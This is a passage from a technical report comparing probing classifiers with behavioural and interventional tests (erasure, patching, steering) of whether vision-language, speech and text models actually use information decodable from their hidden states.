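# Information a multimodal model contains and information it uses: probing compared with behavioural evaluation

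## What it means for a model to contain information and to use it

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes images or recordings together with text and replies in text. Its answer about a picture can differ from the information it holds internally about that picture. If someone shows a vision-language model (a multimodal model for images) a photograph of a banana recoloured blue and asks what colour the banana is, the model may well answer "yellow". Yet Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) report in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* that a small classifier, given only the numbers the model computed while processing the picture, recovers the blue about as well when the model gets the colour wrong as when it gets it right.

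A network can hold information in a form that none of its later steps use. A model may therefore answer a question about colour wrongly even though a classifier trained on its internal numbers can identify the colour. Someone who looked only at the answers might wrongly conclude that the model needs a better image encoder, and someone who only trained classifiers would not discover that the model answers wrongly. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the internal numbers and see whether its answers change. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and their scores don't indicate the limits of today's closed frontier systems.

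### From picture to answer

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, each describing roughly one patch. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors to the language model's input width. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the words of the question. In the notation of *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder computes X = E(I) from the image I, and the projector computes the visual tokens Z = P(X).

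Qwen3-VL is an open-weight model family from Alibaba. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its projector merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one visual token. The model also takes features from three levels of the encoder, projects them separately and adds them to the language model's internal vectors in its first three layers. A classifier trained only on the main projector's output would miss the information these features add.

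Speech models have the same structure, with an audio encoder as the first part. The model in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) has a speech encoder, then an adapter (another name for a projector) with twelve transformer layers, then a language model that assigns probabilities to text tokens. *ALAS* (2025), which compares four speech models, notes that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has a learned adapter, whereas Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct feeds pooled features from the speech recogniser Whisper to its language model without one.

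The language model is a stack of layers, with between 28 and 80 in the models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested. At every layer and every token position, it computes a vector called the hidden state, typically a few thousand numbers long. Attention moves information from one position to another, and the rest of the layer processes each position separately.

The answer starts at one particular place, the last position of the input, or answer position. There the final hidden state h goes through a normalisation step and then through the output head, a fixed matrix with one row w(t) for every token t in the vocabulary. The token's score, its logit, is

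logit(t) = w(t) · norm(h)

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If the model has to answer in one word and always picks the likeliest token, whatever the picture contributes has to pass through this single vector. A model that writes out its reasoning first gets more chances, since each new token can draw on the image positions again.

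Information about the banana's blue colour can fail to reach the output at several points. The encoder may not represent it, or the projector may discard it. It may stay at the image positions if attention does not move it to the answer position. Or it may reach the answer position but lie along a direction to which the output head gives no weight.

### Reading a state and asking a question

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position for each one, trains the probe on some of these states and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network. Training a separate probe for each layer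 shows how accuracy changes with depth.

Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a standard example of probing in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*. Their images come from CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions about properties such as colour, material and number. For eight models, they trained two-layer probes with 512 hidden units on hidden states from the middle and last layers, averaged over all input tokens. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. They also trained a control version of each probe on shuffled labels to see how well it could score by memorising. On many question types, the probes for Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect and scored far higher than their controls. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the margin was small.

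In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) uses an invented accuracy of 87.8 to show that a probe's score can't be called high or low without a comparison. Always guessing the most common label might score nearly as well. So might a probe on a copy of the network with random weights, since even random features preserve much of the input.

The word "contains" needs caution. In an ordinary forward pass, the network gets all its information about the picture from the pixels, so no layer can hold more of that information than the pixels do. By that standard, the image file contains the banana's colour at least as fully as any hidden state computed from it. A probe measures how easily a given kind of decoder can extract the property. We therefore call a property decodable from hidden states if a stated kind of probe predicts it better than a stated baseline on examples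 outside the probe's training data.

A probe's result also depends on the exact property it is trained to predict. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the models had to decide which of two objects was closer. A probe trained to predict the closer object from the hidden state at the answer position stayed near chance on rendered images. A probe for the letter of the correct option, trained on the same states, peaked at 91.3% for the Qwen model and 85.3% for OneVision. Someone who ran only the object probe would have concluded that the hidden state at the answer position did not contain the depth order.

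A behavioural evaluation scores the answers a model gives when asked questions. On multiple-choice questions with k options, random guessing is right 1/k of the time on average, and this chance level is the baseline for comparison. Open-ended answers have no fixed baseline, and the scorer must decide, for example, whether "navy" counts as blue. Models can also favour one option regardless of what the picture shows. Some experimenters correct for this preference before scoring, and the result is called the calibrated output.

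Comparisons between the two methods tend to favour the probe, because it is trained on labelled examples of one task while the model is given only a prompt. A probe like that of Sheta and colleagues also averages over every input position, whereas the model's first word comes from the answer position alone. An input-matched probe, which uses only the positions from which the model produces its answer, removes the second advantage but still has the extra training.

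The logit lens reads hidden states without a trained classifier. It takes a hidden state from an earlier layer and applies the model's own normalisation and output head, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranking of vocabulary tokens at each layer, which shows how the rank of "blue" changes relative to "yellow". One weakness is that early layers may not store information in the format the output head uses. Another is that "blue", "Blue" and "blue" with a space in front can be different tokens, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the highest score among six variants. A refinement called the tuned lens first applies a learned transformation for each layer, which brings the readout closer to the model's final probabilities. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes newer related methods, including J-Lens, which can reveal intermediate concepts that the answer leaves out.

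### Changing the state

These readouts cannot establish whether the model uses the information they find. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing, because the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, on a different task, and the process does not involve the model's own predictions. For example, *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that probes identified the items belonging to the correct solution better than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly, but it declines to conclude that the model had solved the task internally.

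In this report, a model uses information if changing that information inside the model changes its answer in the way the content of the information predicts. For example, if an experimenter changes the model's representation of an object's colour from blue to green, its answer should change from "blue" to "green". If the model produces gibberish instead, the change has disrupted its processing and reveals little about whether it uses the colour information.

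Erasure tests whether a model's output depends on the directions in a hidden state that encode a property. It removes those directions and then runs the rest of the model on the edited state.

Patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with the corresponding values from a run on another input, such as the same banana in yellow. It tests whether the difference between the two inputs, at that layer and position, determines the model's answer.

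Steering adds a chosen direction to a hidden state, often the average difference between the hidden states for two groups of inputs. It tests whether adding that direction can shift the output in a particular way, and how large the addition must be.

Image ablation replaces the image with a blank, noise or an unrelated picture and repeats the test, without editing the hidden states directly. This shows how much of the score depended on the original image.

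Each way of testing whether a model uses information needs its own controls. A hidden state pasted in from another run may disturb the model just because it comes from a different run, so *From Perception to Integration* (2026) counts how often a matched donor moves the scores towards the donor's answer and compares that with control donors. Steering can exaggerate how much a model uses a direction, since a large enough push may change the answer even if the model hardly relies on that direction in normal operation. Models can also score well without seeing the image. In *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), a study of estimating real-world measurements from a single image, the large vision-language models beat ChatGPT 5.5 working from text alone on only one of two image sets.

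### Two toy models

Take a model whose last hidden state has only two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each either +1 or −1. The output head gives "yes" the logit h₁ and "no" the logit −h₁, and ignores h₂. The correct answer is "yes" exactly when h₂ is +1. Four inputs, equally common, cover every case:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | yes | yes |
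| B | −1 | +1 | yes | no |
| C | +1 | −1 | no | yes |
| D | −1 | −1 | no | no |

A linear probe that puts all its weight on h₂ scores 100%, while the model scores 50%, which is chance. Setting h₂ to zero lowers the probe's score to 50% but changes none of the model's four answers. Patching h₁ from B into A flips the answer from "yes" to "no", but patching h₂ from C into A has no effect, so the model does not use the label even though the probe can decode it perfectly from h₂.

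Cruder experiments on the same table could mislead. Copying the whole state of D into A also flips the answer, and because D and A have different labels, a researcher who patched only whole states might attribute the flip to the label when h₁ caused it. Steering can mislead too. Adding 3 to h₁ makes the model say "yes" to every input, which changes the output strongly but does not improve accuracy. The logit lens would show h₁ but not the presence of the label. Yet a simple change to the output head, scoring "yes" by h₁ + 2h₂, would make the model right on all four inputs.

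Probes can also fail to detect information that the model uses. Suppose a middle layer holds two bits, a and b, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe predicts 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0. Classifying (1,0) and (0,1) correctly requires w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Classifying (0,0) correctly requires c ≤ 0. Then w₁ + w₂ + c ≥ w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, so the probe wrongly predicts 1 for (1,1). A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four cases correctly. Ordinary logistic regression fitted to balanced examples does worse, because its fitted weights are zero and it performs at chance.

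A later nonlinear layer can make the label linearly decodable. If it computes u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, a + b − 1), then u − 2v equals the label for all four inputs, and an output head that reads this combination answers every input correctly. Setting a to zero in the middle layer would reduce accuracy to 50%, so the model depends on information about the label that the linear probe could not decode.

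A nonlinear probe on the middle layer would have found the label, but a probe that can compute an exclusive-or may be computing the label itself rather than reading one the model has computed. Belinkov describes a disagreement about how powerful probes should be. Some researchers want simple probes, so that a high score reflects the model's states more than the probe. Others argue that only the most powerful probe gives a fair estimate of the information present. For questions about use, a simple probe seems the better default, provided its failure isn't taken as proof that the information is absent.

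### How much survives to the logits

A model can be right to leave information unused. If asked whether there is a cat in a photograph, it should answer in one word, without describing the wallpaper. Sometimes it should also disregard what the picture shows. In one condition of *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), the picture shows a blue strawberry and the model is asked what colour strawberries usually are.

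Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much of a scene can still be decoded as a model produces such a one-word reply. They asked three open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, whether a named object was in an image. The images were 2,400 CLEVR scenes and photographs of everyday scenes from MSCOCO, which has 80 labelled categories, along with noisy and blurred versions. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states and on the k highest logits for the first answer token, starting with the two for "yes" and "no" and increasing k in multiples of L, the model's number of layers (33 to 41). They kept all versions of an image in the same data split, so no probe was trained on any version of a test image.

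The table below shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on CLEVR. The first three columns give the share of correct predictions, averaged over classes, for the object in the question. The last column gives the average error in counting the other objects, where lower is better.

| What the probe sees | Colour | Shape | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
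| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Top 2L logits | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Top 15L logits | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Top 15L logits, only 20 visible per query | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.55 |

The logits for "yes" and "no" contain almost no information about the object's colour. With a few dozen more logits, a probe recovers the colour about as well as it does from the hidden state. The results are similar for the other two models. From two logits the colour probe scores 0.14 for both, and from 2L logits it scores 0.79 for LLaVA-7B and 0.75 for Llama-3.2-11B. Attributes the question doesn't mention, such as the size of "a blue cylinder", can also be decoded, though less accurately than those it mentions. More information is lost about the rest of the scene. On MSCOCO, a probe on the best hidden state of Qwen3-VL-8B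 detects a person the question didn't ask about with accuracy 0.94, compared with 0.73 from 2L logits and 0.50, which is chance, from two.

The output head is a linear map, and the vocabulary is far larger than the hidden state, so the full list of logits generally determines the normalised final state. Information disappears only as logits are discarded, but a model that always picks the most likely token discards nearly all of them. If "yes" has the highest logit, the model outputs "yes" regardless of the other logits' values and anything a probe finds in them. Fedzechkina and colleagues ran no interventions and say that probing measures availability, but this narrow point doesn't require an intervention.

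Increasing the noise in an image does change the models' answers, from "yes" to "no", so one would expect the top two logits to reflect the noise level. The paper describes the noise level as predictable from these logits with high accuracy, but the linear probes support a weaker claim. For Qwen3-VL-8B on CLEVR, the error in predicting the noise level is 0.78 from the two logits, against a baseline of 1.00, and it falls to 0.05 only with 2L.

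A network keeps a lot of information that its answer leaves out, and part of the reason may be architectural. Residual connections carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, which works against compression. Fedzechkina and colleagues also point out that nobody can know in advance what a general-purpose model will have to answer, and the next question might be about the colour.

The paper's concern is leakage. Many commercial interfaces show users only the top 20 logits, and the last row of the table simulates this by hiding the rest. The colour probe still reaches 0.48 for Qwen3-VL-8B, four times chance. In another test, on CLEVR, probe accuracy levelled off at around 5,000 queries, and 100 were enough to beat random guessing.

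## Grammar in text models: removing a decodable property to see whether predictions change

Most of the tests researchers now run on image and speech models come from earlier work on text, which usually studied grammatical properties. Linguists had already labelled large collections of sentences with each word's part of speech (noun, verb, determiner and so on), so probes had plenty of training data, and they often scored above 90%. These scores did not establish that the model used the grammatical information, though this seemed plausible because guessing a missing word seems to require grammar.

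### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its capacity to memorise. Their control task randomly assigns each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task. The word keeps that tag wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only learn it by recognising each word from the model's hidden state and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

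They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, with about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

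The large nonlinear probes could learn almost any mapping from words to tags, so their 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about grammar. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identity, which probes can read more easily there.

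Control tasks are still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. However, the control has to match the shortcut a probe might use, which differs between experiments. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

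Control tasks assume that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, but some of it comes from the model, because a hidden state that clearly identifies its word makes any mapping from words to labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. The probe therefore looked like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

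### Usable information

There is a short proof that no layer can hold more information about a label than the input does. Let X be the input, Y the label and h(X) a hidden state. Since the network computes h(X) from X alone, the mutual information between input and label splits into two parts:

I(X; Y) = I(h(X); Y) + I(X; Y | h(X))

The last term is the information the input provides about the label beyond what h(X) provides, and it cannot be negative. So I(h(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), which is the data processing inequality. If mutual information were the right measure, probing would be pointless, because the raw text would always score at least as high as any layer.

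Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on how hard the label is to extract. They start from a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it has X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

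I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a restricted V, computation can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the cipher gets almost none of it until someone decrypts the message.

The exclusive-or network from the previous section is a numerical example of this. Logistic regression performs at chance on its middle layer, so the linearly usable information there is 0 bits. After the nonlinear layer, a linear predictor can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both places. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), features create no new information and only make existing information more usable.

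Usable information is defined relative to a kind of probe and a baseline, so anyone who reports it must choose both. Like any probe score, this measure does not establish whether the model uses the information.

### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether a language model relies on grammar. Their model was BERT, which learns by filling in masked words and has hidden states of 768 numbers in the version they used. The main experiment edits the last layer, just before BERT predicts a word:

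1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, for example part of speech, from the hidden states.
2. Project out the directions that the probe relies on. For one direction w of length 1, each hidden state h becomes h − (w · h)w, so every state now has the value zero along w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited states, remove its directions as well, and repeat until a new probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label. This loop is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.
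4. Let BERT predict words from the edited states. Compare its accuracy with the original, and with its accuracy after losing the same number of random directions.
5. Give the property back. Attach a learned code for the correct label to each edited state and retrain the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the damage.

Before any editing, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%. All the figures below except the number of directions are percentages.

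| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After restoring the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
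| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Linear probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than the baseline, but removing this information from BERT did not make its predictions worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict the effect of removal (the rank correlation was close to zero, p = 0.87). This correlation is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result, because six properties are too few to rule out a relationship and the number of directions INLP removed varied from 22 to 738 between properties.

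The phrase-boundary result comes from an experiment in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random removal, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3%. Removing the boundaries had a larger effect in the middle layers than elsewhere. BERT may well use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and then carry them to the last layer, where they no longer matter much.

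The best evidence that BERT uses part of speech comes from the errors it makes when that information is removed. In the masked version, removing information about the 12-class tags cut accuracy on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy after random removal was 83.5%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. Losing information about which kind of word belongs in the gap would produce this sort of error, whereas general damage would not be expected to turn conjunctions into verbs in particular.

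### The 2025 rerun

INLP is imprecise. To erase syntactic dependency, it removed 738 of the representation's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six experiments with two more precise methods.

For each class, mean projection computes the difference between the class's average hidden state and the average of all the others, then projects out that direction. Once every class has the same average, no linear probe can achieve a lower average log loss than a constant guess. This takes one projection per class, so the coarse part-of-speech tags need 12, whereas INLP needed 240. The LEACE method, from *LEACE* (2023), achieves the same result with an exact formula that changes the hidden states as little as possible.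 The paper also found that part of speech could still be decoded from BERT above the majority baseline after 20 rounds of INLP.

In each cell below, the first number is BERT's word accuracy after removing the property, and the second is its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal was again 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
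| Syntactic dependency | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal harmed predictions more than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those two results fail the original study's control. With the newer methods, targeted removal did more harm in every case. The newer results still support the conclusion that BERT uses grammar to predict words, but the effect is much smaller. Removing syntactic dependency lowered performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study, and removing the 45-class tags lowered it by 23 to 29 points, compared with 82.

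Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data for named entities and phrase boundaries. They expected little from rerunning those tests, but without them, the evidence for the clearest case of decodable but apparently unused information comes only from INLP. They report a single run and say that other runs gave similar results.

### Why a drop can mislead, and so can no drop

Removing random directions controls for the number of directions lost, but not for what they contain. Syntactic function is correlated with a word's position in the sentence, for example, so erasing one may damage the other. The restoration step only partly addresses this problem. Elazar and colleagues retrained the word-prediction layer with the correct labels attached, which added 3 to 4 points even on unedited states, so a full recovery can hide some damage to other information.

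A model may use a property even if its performance doesn't drop after erasure, because the erasure may have left another copy of the property intact. Suppose a hidden state holds the same label twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Erasing that copy gives (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can recover the label perfectly from the second coordinate, and so can the model.

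In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the single direction that a probe had found, trained a new probe on what was left, and found that the information could still be decoded. The models were mostly four-layer ones trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. In a transformer that tracked bracket depth, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal. In Mamba, an architecture that uses a recurrent state in place of attention, accuracy on the odd-or-even task was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

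When the single direction was removed, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy on the odd-or-even task and on one that involved composing permutations, which might suggest that they didn't need it. Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, the models lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by no more than 3.9%. One exception was a training run of Mamba on the odd-or-even task, in which removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.514 (chance is 0.5) but didn't reduce the model's accuracy.

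Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a near-zero drop after removing a single direction shows whether the model needed the information. That seems right, but a drop is still some evidence that the model used it. The bracket-tracking transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy after one direction was removed, whereas removing random directions with similar variance had almost no effect, so it must have been using something along that direction.

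Linear erasure can also leave information behind in nonlinear form. In one comparison in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier predicted an attribute of text embeddings with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% after it, where random guessing gives 50%. A model with nonlinear later layers could still use what remains. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) argues that this problem was negligible for the translation model it studied. After LEACE was used to remove syntax, a linear probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of test sentences under almost all conditions, and word-to-word translation barely suffered. Both checks are good practice, but the probe's score counts a sentence as a failure if even one word is wrong, and a linear probe could not have detected nonlinear traces.

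Later layers can also rebuild a property after it is removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on subsequent layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The effect of removal therefore depends on the layer, and the layer where a probe is most accurate is a poor guide to where removal matters most. *LEACE* found the effect of removing part of speech concentrated in BERT's layer 11, though linear probes for it were most accurate in earlier layers. Jiang found a similar mismatch in every pretrained model tested.

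### Patching and dormant pathways

Patching avoids some of these problems because it replaces a value with another realistic value instead of removing it. But patching a single direction, especially one found by searching for whatever changes the answer, may create an effect that the model never produces on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. Given an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third transmits the input to the output.

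Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch in the value from a run on 5 along the diagonal between the first two units. The sum h₁ + h₂ has to rise from 1 to 5, and the patch splits the increase equally, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the third unit is still 1. The patch used variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

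Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence about Mary and John visiting a shop, which breaks off just before naming the person John hands some milk to, and it should continue with "Mary". They searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names and patched it between sentences with opposite orders. They measured success by how much the patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

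| What they patched | Inside layer 8's feed-forward block | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, most of the effect depended on a component that the block's output matrix maps to zero. Patching the whole block did not shrink the gap. In the hidden state, all three patches worked, and Makelov and colleagues present this as a genuine success.

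Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as ordinary facts about the geometry of hidden states. Their main technical argument applies the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the real carrier. Removing the disconnected part of the patch lowers the result from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject a faithful direction.

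This result depends on leaving the trimmed vector at its reduced length. If the patch covers the whole line through that vector, as in the test Makelov and colleagues describe, the output is 5 again. But the diagonal direction then also gives 5, so the toy network doesn't show that the test can distinguish the two directions.

Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the GPT-2 evidence. Shrinking the logit gap by 46.7% changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that halves the gap matters. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably wouldn't generalise.

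When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, they got a success rate of 70% in the hidden state and 4% in the feed-forward block, so both sides agree about where the name order can be found. A direction chosen because it changes the answer needs further evidence before it counts as information the model uses. One simple check is to patch everything at the same location, and work on emotion in speech models adds another by comparing patches of matched rank.

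### Near-perfect probes and few corrected errors

If a model represents the right answer internally but fails to use it, shifting its hidden states along the direction that encodes the answer might correct its mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on medical triage, using 400 short patient cases that physicians had judged hazardous (144) or benign (256). Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, replying in free text, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). A linear probe on its layer 23 hidden states, averaged over the input, separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

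Basu and colleagues then tried to get the model to detect the hazards it had missed without losing those it had already caught. Some attempts used a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can switch on or off.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
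| Random concepts, Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Added direction, layer 22, strength 5, Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Added direction, layer 23, strength 10, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, layer 23, strength 5, Qwen | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The best methods corrected between a fifth and a quarter of the missed hazards. For Steerling-8B, the result in the table came from switching the hazard concepts off, which should make detection worse if the model used them. Random concepts worked about as well. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of many learned features. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards in Qwen, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of detected hazards changed nothing. They suggest that later layers compensate. Random features changed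 nothing either, so it's also possible that the edit didn't properly take effect.

The two successful rows use the same method at neighbouring layers. The paper calls the first "activation patching", but both add the average difference between detected and missed hazards, which is steering. Basu and colleagues computed that difference from the same cases they then steered. Its direction also differs from the probe's, which separated hazardous cases from benign ones; the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.50. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of steering corrects few errors, but it does not establish whether Qwen uses the hazard information that the probe decoded.

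The size of the gap is also uncertain. The paper subtracts the 45% detection rate from the AUROC of 98.2% to get a gap of 53 points, but these are different kinds of score. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe's accuracy is about 96%, compared with 70% for Qwen's answers and 64% for calling every case benign. Some of Qwen's apparent misses were also scoring errors, because the keyword search used to grade its replies matched "call your doctor" but could miss advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined search raised the detection rate to 73%, which reduces the paper's gap to 25 points.

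The probe's task may also have been easy. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients' records. The physician's cases included 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages included 188 of the 256 benign cases. A classifier that used only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that wording alone accounts for much of its success. Image models raise a similar doubt about whether a decodable answer comes from the picture, which image ablation can test.

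Basu and colleagues also propose running the probe as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a human. This would work whether or not the model uses the information, as long as the probe detects hazards rather than the writing style of the physician who wrote the cases.

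## Image questions: models that answer worse than a probe on their own vision encoder

Researchers can run a vision encoder without the language model that normally receives its output, and compare what a simple readout recovers from the encoder with what the full model answers about the same pictures. The readout often scores at least 20 points higher. However, it also tends to benefit from things the full model lacks, such as labelled training examples, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much information the model leaves unused.

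### Six visual tasks with and without the language model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) uses six tasks that require no background knowledge, so a good encoder should come close to solving them alone. In three of them, one image has a marked point and another has four lettered points, and the model has to name the letter of the corresponding point. Depending on the task, the corresponding points are the same spot in a scene photographed under different conditions (low-level matching), the same part of two similar objects, such as the left legs of two animals (semantic correspondence), or parts with the same function, such as handles (object affordance). The other three tasks ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings matches the style of a third, and which of three or four pictures shows a different object from the rest.

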